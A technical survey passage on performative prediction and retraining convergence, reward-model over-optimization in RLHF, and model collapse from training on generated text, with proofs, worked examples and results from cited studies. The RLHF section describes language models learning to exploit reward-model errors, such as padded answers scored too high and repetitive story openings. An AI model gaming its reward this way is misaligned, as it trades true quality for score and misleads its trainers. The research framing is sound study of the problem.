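Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The loss must be *$\gamma$-strongly convex*, meaning its curvature in the parameters is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and its gradient with respect to the parameters must change by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the data point or in the parameters.

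The proof compares retraining after two different deployments, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. At the new model $G(\theta)$, the average gradient on the data from $D(\theta)$ is zero, because $G(\theta)$ minimises the risk there. Switching to the data from $D(\theta')$ changes this average by at most $\beta$ times the Wasserstein distance, so the gradient at $G(\theta)$ is now at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta - \theta'\|$. On these data, however, the minimum is at $G(\theta')$. By strong convexity, the gradient at $G(\theta)$ is therefore at least $\gamma$ times the distance between the two new models. Together these give

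$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

This version of the argument assumes that the minima are not at the edge of the allowed range. Perdomo and colleagues use Wasserstein duality to prove the same inequality without this assumption.

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Taking the stable model as one of the two and repeating the step gives

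$$\|\theta_t - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

For the coin, $\beta = \gamma = 2$, so the factor is $\varepsilon = 0.1$, exactly as in the table. Getting 100 times closer to the stable model takes 7 retrains with a factor of 0.5 and 44 with a factor of 0.9.

A similar argument limits the distance $d$ between the stable model and an optimal one. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimal model's risk higher by at least $\gamma d^2/2$. Switching to the optimal model's own data can lower its risk by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. This reduction must make up for the disadvantage, since the optimal model has the lower performative risk, so

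$$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

For the first coin, the optimal model's loss has $L_z = 0.5$. The bound is then 0.05, while the actual distance is 0.028.

These results assume that the team knows each distribution exactly. When the team has only samples, the theorem guarantees convergence to within $\delta$ of the stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/(2\beta)$ and each retrain uses on the order of $(1/(\varepsilon\delta))^m$ examples, where $m$ is the dimension of the data. For ten features and a label, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is $10^{22}$ examples, ignoring constants. The number is so large because the proof needs the sample to be close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, and fitting a simple model usually requires much less.

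*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) deals with small samples by minimising the worst-case risk over distributions near the sample. Under similar conditions, this procedure also converges to its own stable point, or to a neighbourhood of that point if it finds the worst case only approximately.

### Retraining that never settles

Retraining can fail badly when the data change abruptly in response to the model's prediction. For example, suppose a model predicts a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and its loss is the squared error. The true answer is 1 if $\theta$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. Starting from 1, retraining gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Each new model has zero loss on the data used to fit it, but the largest possible loss, 1, once deployed. Always predicting 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25, but retraining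 never reaches this model, and no stable model exists. The map from $\theta$ to the true answer has no finite sensitivity, because a tiny change in $\theta$ near one half can change the answer by 1.

Gradual reactions can cause the same problem if they are strong enough. Suppose the true answer is $1 - \theta$, roughly as when drivers avoid a road in proportion to the forecast traffic. The sensitivity is 1, which equals $\gamma/\beta$ for the squared error, and retraining from 0 again alternates between 1 and 0. This time a stable model exists, because a prediction of 0.5 would always be right.

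With positive feedback, the parameters can diverge instead. If the answer is $1 + 2\theta$, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, although $\theta = -1$ would predict perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues use examples of this form to show that the limit $\gamma/\beta$ cannot be raised.

Strong convexity is also necessary for the guarantee. For example, let the loss be $\beta y\theta$ for $\theta$ between −1 and 1, where the answer $y$ equals $\varepsilon\theta$. With $y$ held fixed during each retraining, the loss is linear in $\theta$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Retraining therefore jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is, unless it starts at 0.

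### Borrowers who adapt to a credit score

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank, using the credit records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The bank predicts default with logistic regression. Borrowers can change three of their ten features, namely how much of their available credit they use and how many credit lines and real-estate loans they have. They want a low predicted risk, but the cost of a change grows with its square. If $x_S$ stands for these three features and $\theta_S$ for their coefficients, the best response is

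$$x_S' = x_S - \varepsilon\theta_S$$

Two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ move each person to points at most $\varepsilon\|\theta - \theta'\|$ apart, so the map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive. The changes do not affect whether anyone defaults, so borrowers in this simulation can only game the score.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when the data's sensitivity to the model's predictions was small, and diverged when it was large. In a version with two features, retraining reached a stable model near the optimum at the smaller of two sensitivities but oscillated endlessly at the larger one.

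The theorem covers only a small part of this range. From the constants that Perdomo and colleagues give, $\gamma/\beta$ is about 0.02, and only one of the sensitivities they studied, 0.01, is below that limit. The features have a standard deviation of 1, so at the limit a coefficient of 1 would make borrowers change a feature by 2% of a standard deviation. At $\varepsilon = 80$, which they also studied, a coefficient of 0.01 would make borrowers change it by 80% of a standard deviation.

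The guarantee is probably too conservative here. The team also tried taking a single gradient step per deployment instead of fully refitting the model. This converged at small sensitivities too, although every sensitivity they tested was above the theoretical limit for that method. One likely reason is that their $\gamma$ comes only from the regularization term, and the average loss over thousands of borrowers adds more curvature.

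### Neural networks

The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by treating the loss as a function of the prediction. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction, whichever network produced it. They also assume that the data depend on the model only through its predictions, which is realistic for borrowers who never see the bank's parameters.

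Their notion of sensitivity uses the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative difference between two probability densities:

$$\chi^2(D(f'), D(f)) \le \varepsilon\,\|f - f'\|^2$$

Here $\|f - f'\|^2$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions before any deployment. Retraining converges if $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M/\gamma < 1$, where $M$ bounds the slope of the loss in the prediction, $\gamma$ is now the loss's curvature in the prediction, and $C$ bounds how much rarer a deployment can make any kind of input. If the loss is half the squared error and each prediction is a single number between 0 and 1, then $M = \gamma = 1$ and the condition becomes $C\varepsilon < 1$.

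Mofakhami and colleagues prove that a condition on W1 is not enough in this setting. A flexible model's best prediction can differ sharply between neighbouring inputs, so moving the data a short distance can change the best model a lot.

The chi-squared divergence is infinite if a deployment produces data that were impossible before, so it can't be used for the credit simulation above, where every borrower moves to a new point. Mofakhami and colleagues instead simulate applicants who, after a rejection, replace some of their features with values drawn from the original population. Networks trained on these data reached stable predictions.

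The theorem assumes that each retraining finds the network with the lowest risk, which ordinary training does not guarantee. It guarantees exact convergence only if averaging any two allowed prediction functions gives another allowed one. Networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this condition, so for them the theorem guarantees only that retraining ends up near the stable model.

### Does it help to keep old data?

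*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rate $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^t$ is the best possible guarantee for retraining on the latest data alone. It proves the same for a version of the neural-network result whose factor, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}M/\gamma$, no longer contains $C$.

Including data from earlier deployments can extend this limit. Let $q$ be the factor $\sqrt{\varepsilon}M/\gamma$. If each retrain uses equal shares of data from the last two deployments, the guarantee extends from $q < 1$ to $q < 1.155$, under a slightly stricter sensitivity assumption. For example, when the true answer is $1 - \theta$, the successive values are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.5 instead of alternating between 0 and 1 forever.

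Old data can also slow convergence. For the first coin, retraining on the last two deployments gives 0.2, 0.21, 0.2205, while ordinary retraining gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.222. Over two retrains, using old data is guaranteed to multiply the changes in the model by at most $0.866q$, compared with $q^2$ for ordinary retraining, so its guarantee is faster only if $q$ is above 0.866. Even with averaging, the parameters still grow without limit if the answer is $1 + 2\theta$.

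Khorsandi and colleagues also show that, under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, weighting past data can at most halve the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ in the worst case. If the factor is 0.8, for example, getting 100 times closer to the stable model takes 21 ordinary retrains, and no weighting could guarantee it in fewer than about 5.

The credit-scoring experiment measured how much each model's loss changed when the data reacted to its deployment. Using data from two deployments instead of one cut this change nearly in half, especially in the early rounds, and longer histories reduced it further. This is weaker evidence of faster convergence than it seems. Averaging over a long history makes successive models more alike, so the data change less from one deployment to the next even if the model is still far from the stable point.

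### Evidence from real deployments

All these conditions depend on $\varepsilon$, but there is almost no evidence about its value outside simulations. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Most experiments take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. In the credit simulation, for example, Perdomo and colleagues chose the sensitivity themselves.

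Recording a real map would be difficult. Each deployment reveals $D(\theta)$ for only one model, and the results may not be very useful if the team later changes the model's architecture. Testing many models on real borrowers could also be expensive or unethical.

The time people take to respond to a model is another obstacle. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to adjust to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers may take years to learn how a credit model works. With the credit model, a team that waited for the data to settle before each retraining could need decades to reach a stable model.

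If the team retrains before the population has fully reacted to the current model, the data also depend on earlier deployments. This sometimes helps. Suppose again that the answer is $1 - \theta$, but only half the population reacts between retrains. When $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1, the average answer falls from 1 to 0.5 instead of to 0, and the next retrain reaches the stable model. But for the first coin, slow reactions would only delay convergence.

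Real evidence is most likely to come from cases where predictions change outcomes but not inputs. For example, a school may give extra help to students whom a model considers unlikely to graduate. Their past grades stay the same, so one can study how the prediction affects graduation. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention studies of this kind with real data, but the datasets are not public. Data from a single model are often not enough to measure this effect, because students with the same record always receive the same prediction.

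### Separating outside drift from the learner's own

Performative prediction attributes every change in the data to the deployed model, but a recession also changes who defaults on loans. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) derives a bound that includes both causes. At each step, the environment's state determines the data distribution. The next state depends on the current state, the learner's action $u_t$ and outside influences.

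Zaichyk measures movement by the *Fisher–Rao distance*, the length of the shortest path between two distributions within a family. For bell curves with the same fixed variance, it is the difference between their means in standard deviations. Let $d_t$ be the distance the environment would move without the learner's action, and $\kappa_t$ the approximate additional movement due to that action. The *drift budget* over $T$ steps is

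$$C_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_t + \alpha\kappa_t)$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the learner's contribution.

The bound limits the expected gap $\Delta_T$ between the average loss a team observes and the average risk of the same models one step later:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T] \le \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{L}{T}\,\mathbb{E}[C_T] + \frac{Lc}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2$$

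The first term covers chance variation in the observed losses and shrinks as the errors average out. $\sigma$ limits the size of this variation. The second term covers the movement of the environment, where $L$ is the largest change in risk per unit of Fisher–Rao distance. The third corrects for the approximation in $\kappa_t$ and is zero if the environment responds linearly.

Suppose $\sigma = L = \alpha = 1$, the response is linear, and at each step the environment moves by 0.01 for outside reasons and by 0.02 because of the learner. The drift term is then 0.03. The sampling term falls below this after about 7,000 steps, and after that more data help less and less. Eliminating the learner's effect would reduce the drift term by two thirds.

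If retraining converges and nothing else changes, as with the coin, the total movement stays finite and the drift term goes to zero. If retraining oscillates, the environment moves at every step and the drift term remains. The bound covers only how well past losses predict the next step's risk, so a model can satisfy it and still be inaccurate.

Zaichyk also proves a lower bound of the same order, $T^{-1/2} + C_T/T$, for a particular class of environments. In the proof, the state repeatedly takes a small step in one of two directions and returns. The steps change the risk noticeably but affect the data too little for anyone to infer their directions from it. However, the learner's own actions cause all these steps, and the proof considers only evidence from the data. Someone who had a record of the actions and knew their effects could work out the directions, so the lower bound is more convincing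 when the actions or their effects are unknown.

In simulations with a small neural network, a formula based on the sampling term and the two kinds of drift explained 78% of the variation in the gap. A unit of drift caused by the learner counted about 3.9 times as much as a unit of outside drift. This ratio may be specific to the simulation, where the feedback moved the environment along the disagreement between the network's predictions and the true rule.

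Measuring the two kinds of drift is harder in a real system, because a team can't see the full distribution or what would have happened without its model. A summary of the data can understate the drift but not overstate it. In one of Zaichyk's simulations, three such summaries showed 76%, 55% and 33% of the true rate, so a team can't conclude that the data have settled just because the summary it monitors barely changes. To estimate how much of the drift its model causes, a team would need a comparison group that the model's predictions don't affect.

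## What happens when the generator is trained against the learner that scores it?

Borrowers react to a bank's model for their own reasons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), engineers deliberately train the generator, a language model, to write answers that the learner, a *reward model*, scores highly.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers fine-tune a language model on example answers, then sample pairs of its answers and ask people to choose the better one. The reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ a score $\hat r(y)$, and the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is assumed to be

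$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))}}$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is usually a fixed learner during this step, but it changes what the generator writes, unlike a draft model in speculative decoding.

### A shift towards the learner's errors

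Reinforcement learning favours outputs that the learner overrates, whereas an ordinary update has no particular tendency to do so. Let $r(y)$ be an answer's true quality and $\hat r(y)$ the score the reward model gives it, so the reward model's error is $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$. The language model can raise its score by increasing either $r(y)$ or $e(y)$.

In an idealised version of the training, the new model $\pi$ maximises its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$:

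$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{which is highest at} \quad \pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution is $\pi_\lambda$ because the objective equals $\lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$, and the last term is zero only if $\pi = \pi_\lambda$.

As $1/\lambda$ increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. The average error therefore grows whenever higher-scoring answers tend to be more overrated. If the error is random noise, independent of quality, its covariance with the score equals the variance of the noise, which is always positive. True quality also rises in that case, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if higher-scoring answers tend to be worse.

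Suppose a language model writes plain, careful and padded answers. A plain answer is worth 1 point, a careful one 2 and a padded one 0. The reward model scores plain and careful answers correctly but gives padded ones 3. Only 1% of answers are padded before training, so the reward model rarely makes this mistake. The table shows the effect of weakening the penalty. Accuracy is how often the reward model correctly ranks two answers of different kinds.

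| $\lambda$ | Plain | Careful | Padded | Average score | Average quality | Accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 30% | 1% | 1.32 | 1.29 | 95% | 0 |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 5% | 1.61 | 1.47 | 83% | 0.15 |
| 1/2 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 1.96 | 1.48 | 49% | 0.68 |
| 1/3 | 6% | 56% | 38% | 2.31 | 1.19 | 13% | 1.56 |
| 1/4 | 1% | 35% | 64% | 2.62 | 0.71 | 2% | 2.64 |

At first, careful answers mostly replace plain ones, and quality rises with the score. Quality peaks at about 1.51 when $\lambda$ is 0.63, then falls below its starting value while the score keeps rising, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

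At $\lambda = 1/3$, the total variation (TV) distance from the initial model is 0.63. If an ordinary update had moved the same amount of probability from plain answers to careful ones, the reward model's accuracy would have been 86% instead of 13%.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

The KL penalty is meant to keep the language model close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. If the KL divergence is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.1, so the share of answers with any particular flaw can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the KL divergence is 10, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 2.2, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives 0.99998, so a flaw could go from almost absent to almost universal.

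The true distance can be nearly that large. *Best-of-n sampling* generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two answers have the same score, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = n^{-1/(n-1)}\left(1 - \frac1n\right)$$

Choosing the better of two answers already gives a KL divergence of 0.19 and a TV of 0.25. Choosing the best of 60,000 raises these to 10 and 0.9998. Over 500 tokens, a KL divergence of 10 averages only 0.02 per token.

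A different bound is tighter at large distances. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true quality has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the initial model, training can raise its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The same proof works for the reward model's error, so at a KL divergence of 10, the average error could rise by up to 4.5 of its own standard deviations.

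This bound fails for rare, large errors. In the three-kinds example, the standard deviation of the error is 0.30, so the formula gives a maximum rise of 0.53 at $\lambda = 1/3$, but the actual rise is 1.10. Support for a KL penalty therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

### Measurements of over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements. Human comparisons are expensive, so the study replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. The gold model could then score every stage of training.

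With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The formulas imply that the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n sampling, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

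A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run sooner, although this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved much further in KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and fitted them with the reinforcement learning formula. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. But the KL divergence at which quality collapses varies between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the usual KL penalty with a reward for varied output, a 2.8-billion-parameter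 model over-optimized severely at KL values where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not immediately collapse.

The safe distance should also depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit for $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of $m$ Gaussian draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only 11%.

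The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 57% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers, and did not train a language model.

A weaker penalty can also be better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models and varied the penalty's strength fiftyfold. The weakest penalty led to the highest peak rating from the gold model, 1,122 Elo points compared with 357 for the strongest. Models trained with stronger penalties may have needed longer runs to catch up.

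All these studies use a model as the judge of true quality, so they miss any flaw that the judge shares with the reward model.

### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

In the three-kinds example, enough comparisons from the initial model would correct the score for padded answers, because the reward model can give each kind its own score. Ackermann and colleagues consider the harder case of *misspecification*, where no reward model in the chosen class matches human preferences everywhere. The best available model is then a compromise that depends on which answers are common in the training data.

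For example, suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and falls after that, while the reward model can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". If the initial answers all have fewer than 200 words, the reward model correctly learns that longer is better. Training the generator against this reward model then pushes the answers past 200 words, where the rule is wrong. Collecting more comparisons of answers under 200 words would not correct the rule, because it holds for those answers.

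Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model with the lowest risk on the initial answers and $\theta^*$ the one with the lowest risk on the current answers. With unlimited old data, ordinary training finds $\theta^\circ$. On the current answers, the risk of $\theta^\circ$ is at least as high as that of $\theta^*$, and any gap can remain no matter how much old data the team collects.

### New comparisons on current answers

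The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare answers the language model writes now. In the three-kinds example, only 2% of initial pairs contain exactly one padded answer, but at $\lambda = 1/3$ the share is 47%, so the same number of comparisons would give about 24 times as many chances to correct the mistake.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process. In each round, a gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a new reward model learned from the labels, and a language model with 410 million parameters trained against that reward model. After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and became negative, but after four rounds it stayed positive.

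Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. But using only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though there were no more of them than in the first round, so it also mattered which answers the labels covered. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

Starting each round from the initial language model worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, even with a better reward model. New comparisons therefore don't necessarily fix a generator that has already learned to exploit the old scores.

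More frequent updates can reduce the number of labels needed. In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the generator and the reward model after every 64 comparisons and chose pairs on which the reward model was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 simulated human choices, this matched a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. Performance eventually collapsed unless the method also added a small positive amount to every training signal, so fresh data alone do not explain the tenfold reduction. The study extrapolates to a thousandfold reduction at a million choices.

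### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels cost money, so Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the old ones. They give each pair an *importance weight*, the ratio of its probability under the current language model $\pi_i$ to its probability under the initial one:

$$w(y, y') = \frac{\pi_i(y)\,\pi_i(y')}{\pi_0(y)\,\pi_0(y')}$$

The weighted average loss on old pairs then has the same expected value as the ordinary average loss on current pairs. With unlimited data, minimizing the weighted loss gives a reward model as good as $\theta^*$, even if the model is misspecified.

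With limited data, a few pairs can carry much of the total weight. In the three-kinds example, 1,000 old pairs would include about 20 with exactly one padded answer, and at $\lambda = 1/3$ these 20 pairs should carry nearly half of the total weight. The weights can be far more uneven for language models. At a KL divergence of 10, the average log weight of a current pair is 20, so some weights must be at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues grows in proportion to the largest weight.

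To avoid this, they flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns even $e^{20}$ into 1.02, so the reward model learned from almost unweighted data. They also changed the KL penalty so that after each stage it limits the distance from the latest language model instead of the initial one. The table compares versions of the method on a summarisation task. The win rate is the share of summaries that a gold model preferred to the reference summaries.

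| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training with PPO | 59.6% |
| With parts of the training algorithm reset | 60.0% |
| With the new KL penalty, old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone achieved 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage method. Each row comes from one run, and in a separate comparison results varied by about 3 points between runs, so the remaining 1.1 points could be due to chance. Ackermann and colleagues did use unflattened weights in a two-dimensional toy problem, where ordinary training stalled and the reweighted version came close to the best solution. This supports the theory, but the language-model results provide little evidence about importance weighting.

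### Adapting without labels

A third approach uses current answers but no new comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, in which the reward model learns preferences from labelled source data while making its embeddings of the source and target data similar. A critic network estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance ($W_1$) between the two sets of embeddings, much as in a Wasserstein GAN, and the reward model learns to reduce it.

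The theory bounds the target error by the source error plus $\tfrac12 K W_1$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward model. Like other bounds based only on inputs, this bound as stated can fail, for example if people's preferences reverse between two nearby groups of answers.

The next table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on source labels and one trained on target labels. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human grades.

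| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Clean text → noisy internet text | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten examples → a full safety dataset | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments → long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL matched target labels when only the language changed, but closed 14% of the gap for long essays. None of these tests involved a generator trained against the reward model, and in that setting the method might do harm. Unlabelled answers can show that padding has become common, but not that people dislike it, and making padded answers look more like the old ones could hide the difference.

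### Why accuracy is not enough

A reward model can rank every pair of current answers correctly and still train a language model slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the variance of the reward model's scores also matters. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so an accurate reward model can still give all the likely answers almost the same score. The language model then gets almost no signal about which way to change. In the paper's theorem, the minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes this minimum ten times longer.

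They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using reward models trained on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also squeezed the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset |
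|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate but raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because one of only six reward models was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where an inaccurate reward model is more likely to cause over-optimization. The best reward model also differed between language models,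 so Razin and colleagues argue against ranking reward models without considering which language model they will train.

The story-writing experiments showed a similar mismatch. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story were more accurate on a fixed test set than those that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct ones produced language models with higher peak gold ratings. An earlier version of one reasoning reward model, with 79.2% accuracy, also produced a better language model than a later version with 82.3%.

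The gold model answered directly and belonged to the same model family as the direct reward models, so it may just have shared their biases. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the resulting stories, it chose those from the direct reward models in only 42 of 80 cases. Stories could also get high gold ratings despite an obvious flaw. In one setting, the highest-rated version trained with a direct reward model opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

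## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

A story generator that opens 94% of its stories with the same line does further harm if those stories become training data for the next model. In such a chain, each model generates the training data for its successor. The evaluation target stays the same as the training distribution changes, because a language model still has to predict text that people write. If $f_t$ is the model trained at generation $t$, the question is how its risk on real data, $R_0(f_t)$, changes as $t$ grows. Such chains can end in model collapse, but researchers disagree about what that term means.

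### A Gaussian fitted to its own samples

Collapse doesn't require a neural network. Draw $n$ numbers from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ numbers from the new one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. Measured from the true mean, this average would be $\sigma^2$ in expectation, but the sample mean differs from the true one by an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2/n$. The expected fitted variance is therefore $(1 - 1/n)\sigma^2$, and after $t$ generations

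$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac1n\right)^t \sigma^2$$

With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 generations. Most chains end up with less, and the median is about 13%, because a few chains with a large variance pull up the average.

Rare values disappear first. If the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean has not moved, the total variation (TV) distance between the original and new Gaussians is only 0.24. But the share of samples more than two original standard deviations from the mean has fallen from 4.6% to 0.1%.

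Collapse still happens when the variance estimate divides by $n - 1$ instead of $n$, even though this keeps the expected variance at $\sigma^2$. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long series of such factors usually shrinks the result, just as gaining 50% and then losing 50% leaves 75%. For $n = 100$, the median variance after 1,000 generations is about 0.004% of the original. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this estimator the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared Wasserstein-2 ($W_2$) distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The squared distance is the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*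 (2025) argues for defining collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single chain of models, because developers train only one chain and never see the average over many.

The distance grows because the fitted mean wanders away from the true one, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. The variance shrinks for a different reason. With maximum likelihood, the wandering slows as the variance shrinks, and the expected squared distance never exceeds $2\sigma^2$. So the choice of estimator determines whether the expected error is bounded, but the variance vanishes with either estimator. The collapsed Gaussian is also stable in the sense of performative prediction, since its samples are all identical and refitting to them changes nothing.

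### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on the wikitext2 dataset, cut into 64-token blocks. The fine-tuned model then generated a 64-token continuation of every block, and these continuations became the next generation's training set. They trained nine generations of the model on generated text and repeated the experiment five times.

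*Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on real text lowered a language model's perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training set also included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Even the worst models were still much better at the task than the model before fine-tuning. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced.

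The experiment probably exaggerated the loss of variety, because its models generated text with beam search, which favors the most probable continuations instead of sampling. Unusual continuations were therefore rare from the start. The benefit of keeping 10% of the real text is hard to isolate, because the models that kept it trained for ten passes over the data and the others trained for five.

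### Replacing, accumulating and adding real data

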